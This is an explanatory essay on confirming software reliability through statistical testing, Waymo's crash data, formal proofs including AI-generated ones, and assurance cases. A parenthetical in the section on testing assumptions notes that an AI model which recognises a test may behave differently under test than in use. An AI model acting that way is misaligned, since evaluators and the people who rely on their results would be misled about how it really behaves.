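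"Confidence" here means that a bad program would rarely pass. It isn't the probability that this program is good, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to include that belief explicitly. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about the program and treats every success rate q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n successes, the weight on each value of q is proportional to qⁿ. The chance of m more successes is then

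∫₀¹ qⁿ⁺ᵐ dq ÷ ∫₀¹ qⁿ dq = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For the next test alone (m = 1), this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after 4,600 passes the program has about one chance in 4,600 of failing the next test. For as many tests again (m = n), it is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over a half when n is large, so the assessor should give only about even odds that the program will pass 4,600 more tests. Littlewood and Strigini obtain the same result for running time. An assessor who has seen t hours without failure, and has no other information, should give even odds of another t hours without failure.

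A uniform prior is pessimistic, because it treats a program that fails half the time as just as likely as one that almost never fails. An assessor may reasonably start with a more favorable opinion, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and will test for only a thousand. That person must be almost certain that the program meets the target before testing starts.

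A proof of correctness might justify part of such a belief and reduce the testing needed. A developer's track record justifies less than one might expect. If a method has produced ten successful programs out of ten, the same formula gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next will not succeed. Littlewood and Strigini add that few methods have even this record if "success" means extremely high reliability.

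### One failure in a billion hours

The arithmetic works for hours or miles as well as tests, provided failures arrive at random and at a constant rate.

| Claim | Needed without failure, 95% confidence | Needed without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 tests | 4,600 tests |
| Under 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 tests | 46,000 tests |
| Under 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

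A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Even that much testing would give only even odds of a second billion hours without failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around these numbers, the most obvious being to test many copies at once. For a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that ten copies would take about 114,000 years to produce a single failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Laboratories can rarely afford more than ten copies.

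Faster testing saves the most time for programs that rarely receive inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a day in service could meet the same target after about 1.3 years of testing. For the same reason, 4,600 tests are practical for a shutdown program that acts once a year. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time and would take over a million years. Butler and Finelli warn that even when inputs are rare, checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

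Testers also fix the faults they find, so a program's past failures make it look worse than it now is. *Reliability growth models* correct for this by estimating the current failure rate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini consider these models accurate in many cases for modest reliability targets, but they see diminishing returns from longer testing. After 40 failures in tests of one command and control system, testing had taken 22 times as long as the average time between failures that the system had reached. After 130 failures, it had taken 70 times as long. Testers first find the faults that show up most often, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trends from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last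 fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Having separately written programs vote on each result improves reliability, but to measure the improvement, testers would have to observe how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. If the programs failed independently, testers could instead check each one to a feasible level and multiply the failure rates to find how often they fail together. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who work separately may still get the same ones wrong.

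Both papers conclude that nobody can establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone. A program might be that good, but its makers would not know until it had run for a very long time in service. Littlewood and Strigini would therefore design systems so that their software need not be so reliable. They cite draft British guidance for nuclear plants under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. An operator who needs greater reliability has to add a separate safety mechanism.

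### Driverless cars and human drivers

Human driving is much less safe than airline flight, so a car company can hope to show from operating experience alone that its driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. American traffic kills roughly 12 people per billion miles. By the 3/p rule, a driverless fleet needs about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse than that, and 2.5 billion to show that it is ten times better.

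Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the rate of deaths per mile with human drivers, that distance would bring about 3.3 deaths on average, with a 4 per cent chance of none. So if nobody had died, the distance would be just enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's death rate was lower than the human rate. If one person had died, Waymo would need about 395 million miles to show the same.

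Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it reports them together with serious injuries. Its percentages imply roughly these numbers of crashes.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

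The data therefore include at most about three fatal crashes, not counting any for which Waymo was still waiting for a police report. If even one was fatal, the record does not yet show at 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than the average driver. The comparison is also rough. The national death rate includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts each of its cars involved in a crash, whoever caused it.

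The injury figures are much stronger because they are based on many more crashes. With 183, chance alone would move the rate by only about 15 per cent either way. Waymo compares its cars with ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. That figure is a national estimate and may not fit every city, but without the adjustment the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The airbag comparison makes no such adjustment and also gives 82 per cent.

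Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis had far fewer reported crashes than human drivers, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

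This is convincing evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average drivers would have on the same city streets. It is weaker evidence about other places. The reduction in injury crashes was 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate of such crashes was nearly three times as high in San Francisco. None of the cities gets much snow. The average driver is also a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody has good figures for how far sober drivers drive.

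Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a Californian freeway on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. According to Waymo, the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not count against it in a table of crashes.

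### What the calculations assume

The formulas assume that the tests resemble use. Suppose one real demand in 500 on the shutdown program comes from a kind of pipe break that the testers never thought of, and the program always fails on it. It could pass 4,600 tests, or 4.6 million, and still be twice as bad as the operator's limit. The Therac-25 at Tyler likewise seemed safe until its operator learned to type quickly. (An AI model that can recognise a test may create this difference between tests and use by itself.)

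They also assume that the software stays the same. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of its miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because it would have too few to judge each release separately. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles in March, which means the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, a single release would need 15 months to reach 250 million miles and over 12 years to reach 2.5 billion.

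Waymo can reply that its fleet has grown quickly, so recent miles dominate the total, and that pooling miles across releases is cautious if each release is at least as good as the last. It is hard to know whether that condition holds. Waymo took corrective action after similar freeway incidents in May, and the state says its cars went on entering construction zones. Littlewood and Strigini thought that only a long run without failure after a fix could give high confidence that the fix had added no new fault. Waymo decides whether a version is safe enough before releasing it, using simulations, other tests and a written safety case. It uses the crash record only afterwards, to check whether that process works.

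Finally, somebody has to recognise each failure. If testers miss one failure in ten at random, the claim that 4,600 clean tests can support weakens only slightly, to about one failure in 900. But if testers cannot recognise a whole class of failures, such as radiation doses that are wrong but look plausible, no number of tests will reveal those failures.

### Whether software failure is random at all

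A program given exactly the same circumstances will do the same thing, so some engineers think it makes no sense to give it a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the usual models treat each run of a program like the toss of a biased coin, with the same chance of success every time, and that this is seldom true.

One of their examples is a program with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535 and then causes a wrong output. It works correctly 65,535 times and is certain to fail on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, since no copy has run for more than an hour.

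Standards bodies are also divided. DO-178C, the main aviation software standard, gives no guidance on these methods because the available ones "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted by Daniels and Tudor. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, and its advisory annex lists the failure-free tests needed for each safety integrity level.

Ladkin and Littlewood, whom Daniels and Tudor quote, defend the statistics but accept that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. The uncertainty is about when they will arise. Butler and Finelli likewise place the randomness in the environment that supplies the inputs.

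This answers the leap-year example fairly well. The 35,040 hours are one long test that stopped a day too soon. If the testers had instead set the program's clock to 4,600 dates drawn at random from a four-year cycle, they would have had a 96 per cent chance of including a 29 February. Testers can similarly start the counter from random values. The program would then fail about once in 65,536 runs, so a claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs would be true. But the claim would be of little use to someone who switched on a thousand machines at the same moment, because they would all fail together.

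But testers can randomise only the factors they know are relevant. A tester who never thinks of the date, for example, will not vary it. Daniels and Tudor are right that it is very hard to list everything in a program's environment that affects it. They accept that the coin model may suit a simple interlock that stores nothing between runs, but most programs store a great deal.

Their objection does not make very high reliability targets possible to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli had noted that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers need more evidence, because they have to estimate it at each moment. Daniels and Tudor also agree with Littlewood and Strigini that testing cannot confirm such high targets. The disagreement matters mainly for more modest claims, such as one failure in 1,000 demands, and for companies that want to use ready-made software in critical systems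 because it has worked well elsewhere.

Daniels and Tudor would rely on mathematical verification, backed up by testing. (Tudor's company makes a verification tool.) They support the existing aviation approach by noting that in nearly 30 years, no airliner was destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor, DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements. This argument also relies on operating experience, though with a standard instead of a single program. It assumes that the next program will resemble the earlier ones, which is the kind of assumption they criticise. It also excludes accidents caused by faulty requirements. By their own account, the software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, did what its requirements specified.

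Better data could settle much of this. Before release, testers could publish an estimated failure rate, with a margin of error, for each of several hundred programs, and someone else could then count the failures in service. If the real rates fell within the margins about as often as the testers had predicted, the method would be sound enough for ordinary use, whatever the objections to its assumptions. If the real rates were regularly higher, especially for programs that store a lot of data between runs, Daniels and Tudor would be right. Littlewood and Strigini cite one industrial case in which later use confirmed predictions from testing, so such comparisons are possible. They would work for rates around one failure in 1,000 demands, but not for one in a billion hours, because there would be almost no failures to count.

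## What a proof of correctness shows

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every input the specification allows. Such a proof does not depend on which inputs occur or how often, and it must cover rare cases such as a leap day or a counter about to return to zero.

The Class3 variable in the Therac-25 is a simple example. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever Class3 was zero, so engineers would want to prove that Class3 is never zero after a pass through the set-up routine. If its value before the pass was k, the original routine stored k + 1, except that it stored zero when k was 255. The proof therefore fails at k = 255, which reveals the fault behind the Yakima accident. A tester could have run the original routine 200 times without seeing a zero. The repaired routine stores the same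 non-zero number whatever k was, so the property holds on every pass.

The proof would not show that the turntable's sensors work. Regulators who accept a proof as grounds for trust have to decide how much such gaps matter.

### The first Darlington verification

Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, faced this decision in the late 1980s, when the Darlington power station in Ontario was nearly ready to start. The station's two independent systems for shutting down a reactor in an emergency were the first nuclear safety systems in the country to rely on software. In *Parnas Tables*, a talk about his year on the verification team, Kelly recalls that the software worked and that its developers had tested it extensively. But the board did not think they had engineered it properly, many design documents did not exist, and nobody could quantify its reliability.

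The board turned to Parnas for advice. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the procedure he proposed. First, the station's owner, Ontario Hydro, and the reactor's manufacturer used existing documents and their experts' knowledge to write mathematically precise tables describing what each shutdown system should do. A made-up example might look like this.

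| Pressure in the cooling circuit | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| Below 9.9 megapascals | Off |
| At least 9.9 but below 10.0 | Same as before |
| 10.0 or more | On |

Every possible pressure must fall in exactly one row, so no two of the conditions c₁ to cₙ may be true together, and at least one must always be true. If the last row began "above 10.0", an engineer checking the table would notice that no row covered a pressure of exactly 10.0.

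Next, a team of analysts read the code and wrote a similar table for each subprogram, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs. This removed all the intermediate variables that make code hard to follow, but Kelly's sample, a file with 34 executable lines, needed about 21 pages of tables, and the full set filled 24 thick binders.

Another team, independent of the one that had read the code, then compared the two sets of tables. If a programmer had written "greater than 10.0" where the specification required "10.0 or more", the tables would differ only at 10.0, which random tests might never try. For each mathematical difference, the analysts worked out whether the system would behave differently. They did nearly all of this by hand, then presented the results to the board at a meeting chaired by an independent consultant.

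Ontario Hydro had agreed to all this reluctantly. By Kelly's rough estimate, the verification would cost 18 million dollars, while interest on the money borrowed to build the station came to about 1.8 million dollars a day. The verification would therefore cost about ten days' interest, provided it did not delay the licence. Wassyng and colleagues report that the delay in approval proved extremely costly.

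In 1990 the board granted a conditional licence for a fixed number of years. It was satisfied that the software would work correctly and safely, but it allowed no changes. Even a small change would have made the software difficult to judge without repeating the whole exercise. The board therefore ordered Ontario Hydro to redesign the software to make it maintainable.

Kelly concludes that the company spent more than 30 million dollars "with no increase in safety". His slides also quote a remark that one coding error did affect safety, though they list it under "misconceptions" and "issues" without indicating which it was. But Kelly ends by observing, "Correctness is not enough. You must demonstrate correctness." Even if he is right that safety did not increase, the board had good grounds in 1990 for believing that the software was safe, which it had lacked in 1987.

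### Designing software for proof

Ontario Hydro carried out the redesign in the 1990s and made verification part of the development work. The developers wrote both the requirements and the design as tables. They could then check the design against the requirements and the code against the design, which split one large comparison into two smaller ones. They also listed likely future changes and confined each to a single module. Where they expected a constant to change, they proved the result for a range of values, so a later adjustment within that range would need no new proof.

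*Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012) describes how custom software turned the tables into theorems for PVS, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks them. The engineers proved about 70 per cent of the more than 200 blocks in the two designs this way. They wrote careful arguments by hand for the rest, which involved matters such as timing. One of the two new systems had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and about 40,000 lines of code, including comments.

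They also repeated by hand everything PVS had done. A fault in the tool could have hidden a fault in the shutdown software, and regulators give little credit to a tool whose own errors nobody would notice. Lawford and Wassyng suggest that future projects use two different tools instead.

The automated proofs made changes much less daunting, because the engineers could rerun every proof overnight and see which had failed. The regulator no longer had to examine everything, and instead chose one part of the finished system and reviewed its verification in detail. The developers could not predict which part it would choose, so they had to do all of the work properly.

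### What the proof leaves out

Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks. *Correctness* means the program meets its specification, *intent* means the specification meets the requirements, and *innocuity* means any part of the program not called for by the requirements is harmless. Comparing code with a specification, as in the Class3 example, establishes only correctness.

The A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 is an example of a failure of intent. In the simplified account in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, the argument for the design would have looked like this:

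- Requirement R: the pilot can use reverse thrust on the ground but not in the air.
- Specification S: the software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning.
- Assumption E: the wheels turn when the aircraft is on the ground, and only then.

E and S together imply R, and the software did what S required. An engineer could have proved both facts, but E was false on the wet runway.

A proof at least requires someone to write E down. Whether anyone notices that E is false depends on who reads it, and a pilot is more likely to think of a wet runway than a logician is. Lawford and Wassyng therefore choose a notation first for how readable it is to specialists in the field. Nuclear engineers could read the Darlington tables and judge whether they described a sensible reactor.

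Other assumptions concern the machine. Kelly complains that the first Darlington verification ignored the compiler, the core of the operating system and the timing of the program. The analysts had derived their tables from source code, which describes what the processor does only if the compiler translates it correctly.

Engineers don't have to assume that the compiler is correct if they prove properties of the compiled program itself. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about the complete behaviour of a compiled program running on Linux on x86 processors. Such a proof would also expose a secret password that a compiler had inserted, as in Thompson's attack, if the specification ruled such passwords out. The engineers still have to assume that their models of the processor and of Linux are accurate.

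Innocuity is easy to overlook because programmers usually add the extra code with good intentions. Kelly quotes a remark from Darlington that the programmers "had added something extra thinking that they were improving things". Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a mathematical library. A developer who needs only the trigonometric functions usually installs the whole library, and a proof about the cosine function does not cover the rest.

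### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. All three systems were designed to coordinate several computers. The researchers found the bugs by testing the systems and reading their code. Some of the bugs could crash a server or give users wrong results.

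Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connected the proved part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. The researchers found no mistakes in the proved protocols. This is good evidence that the proofs worked for what they covered, though three research systems are a small sample. The locations of the bugs also give testers a good idea of where to look. The researchers built a testing kit aimed at the boundaries of the proved code and the assumptions behind the proofs, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

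People who work on verification still worry about the same gaps. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing these has become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proving. Their employer sells verification services, so it has an interest in that work remaining difficult. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean so many different things. Both posts rely on experience and argument rather than a count like that of Fonseca and colleagues.

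Many of the tools now partly protect against their own faults by passing every proof to a small *proof checker*, which accepts it only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for AI, because nobody needs to trust the language model that wrote the proof. If the model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

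### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, the main objection to proofs was the work they required. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took 20 person-years. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that it has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof, so the team verified roughly two lines of code per person per working day. When the developers later added one feature, updating the proofs took about one more person-year. Critics of verification had predicted this problem in 1979, and the same problem led the Canadian board to forbid changes at Darlington.

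Donaldson spent 12 years mainly on formal methods before turning to *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. He found that fuzzing exposed real bugs in programs of millions of lines, while proofs rarely worked at that scale. He thinks the AI models of late 2025 changed this.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with a company called Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random data to a library. Claude proved that the tests would succeed on all inputs, not just those already tried.

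EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, failing one of its built-in checks or misusing memory. No amount of fuzzing could have established this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks.

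The claim covers only single-threaded programs that are compiled for RISC-V processors, have a fixed amount of memory and run on Linux as the proof models it. The proof does not cover the same library compiled for an x86 laptop, because the compiled instructions are different. It also does not cover parts of a library that the test programs never call. Claude patched some libraries before proving anything about them, so anyone still using an unpatched version has a library with a known bug.

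The proofs mainly show that the programs do not crash, and establish little about whether the answers are right. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could pass. The seL4 proof went further and showed that the code does what its specification requires. Comparing the two projects therefore exaggerates how much the time needed for the same kind of proof has fallen, though a drop from years to weeks for 123 libraries is still enormous. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, matches the published standard. That proof comes much closer to showing that the answers are right.

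Even the narrower property is worth having. According to OpenNET, the project uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in a widely used library that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a program read memory out of bounds and 8.5 million computers crashed.

That study also tested a less laborious approach, automatically checking small pieces of a program up to a fixed limit on how long they run. The researchers wrote 73 such proofs for four embedded operating systems. The median proof took 72 minutes to develop and covered 185 lines of code. Developers can therefore get some of the benefit of a proof of correctness without proving anything about the program as a whole.

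As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI to prove security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal. One of these is that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The AI wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a proof checker checked them all. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that people have to trust, which is three times the length of seL4's code.

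### Combining proof with testing

Lawford and Wassyng warn against using proofs as a reason to test less, because engineers prove things about a model of the system but test the system itself. An assessor can also combine evidence from proofs and tests in a single calculation. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, credits Littlewood with the idea behind this calculation, that software may be "possibly perfect" and an assessor can estimate the probability that it has no faults.

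Call that probability q. If the program does have a fault, suppose it fails with probability p on each demand. A fault-free program passes every test, and a faulty one passes n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of n passes is

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a program which has passed n tests will also handle the next m demands is therefore

[q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ]

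Nobody knows p, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest answer, which is why the method is called *conservative Bayesian inference*. This value is neither high nor extremely low, because a program that fails often would probably have failed a test, and one that almost never fails will probably get through the next m demands too.

Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a shutdown program is fault-free, and it has passed 4,600 tests. The operator wants to know whether it will handle the next 46,000 demands. In the worst case for this prediction, a faulty program would fail about once in 19,000 demands. It would have a 78 per cent chance of passing the tests but only a 9 per cent chance of handling the next 46,000 demands. Even with this worst-case failure rate, the overall chance that the program handles them all is 96 per cent.

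| Demands still to come | No prior information | q = 0.5 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the tests | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 10 times as many | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 100 times as many | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The first column of results uses the uniform prior from the earlier calculations. The other two are worst cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the benefit as a tenfold multiplier, since n hours of testing now support a claim about the next 10n. The table shows that this benefit comes from q. The answer never falls below q, however many demands are still to come, because a fault-free program handles all of them. The assessor could have claimed 0.95 without any tests, so the 4,600 tests add only about one percentage point in the worst case.

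Confidence from q also has an advantage over confidence from tests when a program's users change. The test record may no longer be relevant, but a fault-free program stays fault-free as long as the assumptions about its surroundings still hold.

### Extending confidence year by year

Aircraft makers need confidence in about a billion hours of flight, and even with a tenfold multiplier they would need 100 million hours of testing. But they do not need all that confidence on the first day. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the few aircraft in service in the first year will fly about 100,000 hours in total. To support a claim about those hours, the manufacturer needs 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies of the system could complete in six weeks.

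If the first year passes without a failure, the manufacturer has 110,000 hours of evidence, enough to support the same claim about the next 1.1 million hours. The permitted flying time grows elevenfold each year, and the total would pass a billion hours in the fifth year. Real fleets grow more slowly than that, so the evidence should be enough to support the claim for each year's flying.

Even with a worst-case risk of 4 per cent every year, the total risk cannot exceed 5 per cent, because the same program flies every year and it either has a fault or does not. But if the aircraft depended on a hundred such programs, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being fault-free, an average of five would have faults. The manufacturer would then need a much higher q for each program.

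The scheme also depends on the program never failing. A single failure proves that the program has a fault, which reduces q to zero. Engineers would then have to repair the program, and the assessor would have to start again with a new estimate.

### Where the 95 per cent comes from

One objection is that the result depends on q, which is a judgement. An assessor who starts with 0.5 instead of 0.95 gets 0.60 instead of 0.96 from the same tests.

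A developer's good track record is unlikely to establish that a new program is fault-free, because the developer can rarely know that earlier programs were fault-free, only that they have not failed yet.

Rushby proposes listing the ways in which a verification can go wrong, considering how the engineers have dealt with each, and giving each a weight. Suppose an assessor allows a 2 per cent chance that the specification misses something important, and 1 per cent each for a faulty compiler, for harmful code that nobody asked for, and for a mistake in the model of the hardware. The total is 5 per cent, so q is at least 0.95 if her list is complete.

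Every number on that list is debatable. If Leveson is right that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements, 2 per cent may be far too low for the specification. Changing it to 20 per cent would reduce q to 0.77, and the proof of the code, however good, would not raise it.

A defender of the method can reply that the operator has to decide in any case whether to switch on the reactor, and that a written estimate is easier to criticise than an unwritten one. Two assessors could list their estimates independently. If one gave the specification a 2 per cent chance of a serious omission and the other gave it 20 per cent, the operator would know to spend the next month having reactor engineers reread the specification rather than running more tests.

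## Whether a written argument can justify trust

Someone deciding whether to switch on a machine may have a proof about part of its software, a few thousand test results and the opinions of several engineers. An assurance case is a written argument that combines such evidence. Engineers usually call it a safety case when it is about safety.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe the parts of an assurance case. A *claim* is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. *Evidence* is a record of something people observed, such as a test report. The *argument* is the reasoning that the evidence establishes the lower claims and that these establish the main one. Many steps also need an *assumption*, a claim without which the step would fail. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

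### A case for an infusion pump

Suppose a manufacturer sells a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Too much morphine can stop their breathing, so the top claim is that the pump never gives a patient more than 10 milligrams in any 60 minutes.

A small program called the limiter cuts power to the motor after 95 turns in any 60 minutes. Each turn pushes out at most 0.104 millilitres, and each millilitre contains 1 milligram of morphine. The most the pump can push out in 60 minutes is therefore

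95 × 0.104 × 1 = 9.88 milligrams

The case needs four lower claims.

| Claim | Support | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The motor makes at most 95 turns in any 60 minutes | A proof about the limiter's code, tests on finished pumps, and records showing that the proved program is the installed one | The limiter restarts its count on the hour |
| Each turn pushes out at most 0.104 millilitres | Measurements of 50 pumps | The manufacturer switches to slightly wider tubing |
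| Each millilitre contains at most 1 milligram | An assumption about how the hospital prepares its bags | A nurse fits a bag of double strength |
| The patient never receives more in 60 minutes than the pump can push out in that time | Tests with kinked and loose tubes | Morphine builds up behind a kink and then reaches the patient all at once |

A limiter that restarted its count on the hour would allow 95 turns just before two o'clock and 95 just after, or 19.76 milligrams within minutes. If the specification said "in each hour" instead of "in any 60 minutes", this limiter would meet it, and the patient could die despite a flawless proof.

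The last claim is easy to forget because it doesn't involve the software. *5 Criteria for Credibility*, a set of slides with a similar example, includes the question of whether the dose a pump emits is the dose the patient receives.

Even if all four claims are true, they concern only one pump. A patient connected to two pumps could receive nearly 20 milligrams while each pump stayed within its limit. The National Research Council's 2007 report on dependable software warned that an emergency patient may be attached to a dozen or more devices, all designed in isolation. The hospital would need its own argument about the patient, which would include the manufacturer's case.

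### Making the case easy to check

The 2007 committee divided the argument for a critical property into three parts. The developer shows that the specification and the assumptions together satisfy the requirement, that only certain components matter, and that those components behave as specified.

The second part saves work in the same way as isolating an online shop's billing software. In a language such as C, one part of a program can overwrite another's data. If the manufacturer had written the limiter and the pump's display program in such a language and the two shared memory, the committee would have treated the display code as relevant too. Giving the limiter its own processor and memory avoids this.

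The committee wanted developers to build the case alongside the software, partly because moving the limiter to its own processor is usually expensive once the design is finished.

The committee's rule of thumb was that reviewing a case should take at most a tenth as much work as building it. If the manufacturer spent 50 weeks on the pump's case, an engineer hired by the hospital should need no more than five weeks to check it. The rule quantifies Jackson's requirement in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* that a case be auditable, meaning easy for an outsider to check.

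He also wants a case to be complete and sound. A complete case leaves no gaps for the certifier to fill, so the manufacturer has to state any assumption it cannot justify and say who will be responsible for it. Here, the hospital would be responsible for the strength of the bags. In a sound case, the evidence supports every claim. Testing a program on only some of its inputs, for example, does not show that the program is correct.

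Jackson compares a case to a formal proof, which is hard to construct but easy to check. The comparison works for what the case includes, but if its writers never thought of a kinked tube, a reviewer can confirm every step without noticing the omission. Jackson would allow certifiers who lack expert knowledge of the product, and they may be especially likely to miss it.

### Searching for objections

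Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 largely to make authors look for what they have missed. They call a reason to doubt a case a *defeater*. Some defeaters show that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example because the 50 measured pumps had older tubing. Others are evidence that the claim is false, such as a hospital record of a patient who received 14 milligrams in an hour.

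They consider a case good enough only if it is *indefeasible*, meaning that its authors have dealt with every objection they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This does not require certainty. A nurse might still fit the wrong bag after scanning its barcode, and the manufacturer may decide that this is rare enough to accept, but it has to know about the doubt and accept it deliberately.

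To expose gaps, Bloomfield and Rushby want the lower claims in each step to guarantee the higher one, not just make it likely. The argument for the pump would therefore have to include a claim, with evidence, that its table covers every way the pump could give an overdose. If the evidence does not yet support that claim, they suggest adding a placeholder claim that something is missing, as a constant reminder.

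They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure of this compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true with its probability if *c* is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose the manufacturer worries that the limiter restarts its count on the hour. Its test equipment sets the pump's clock to exactly one o'clock before each test, then holds the button down for two hours. A limiter with this fault would allow 95 turns at one o'clock and 95 more at two, so it would never allow more than 95 in any 60 minutes. Both probabilities are therefore 1 and the measure is zero, so the manufacturer would learn nothing about this fault even from a thousand such tests.

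If the tests instead started at random times, a faulty limiter might have only a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing them all, and the measure would be 0.99 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question without calculating anything. In this example, asking it would be enough to reveal the problem with the clock.

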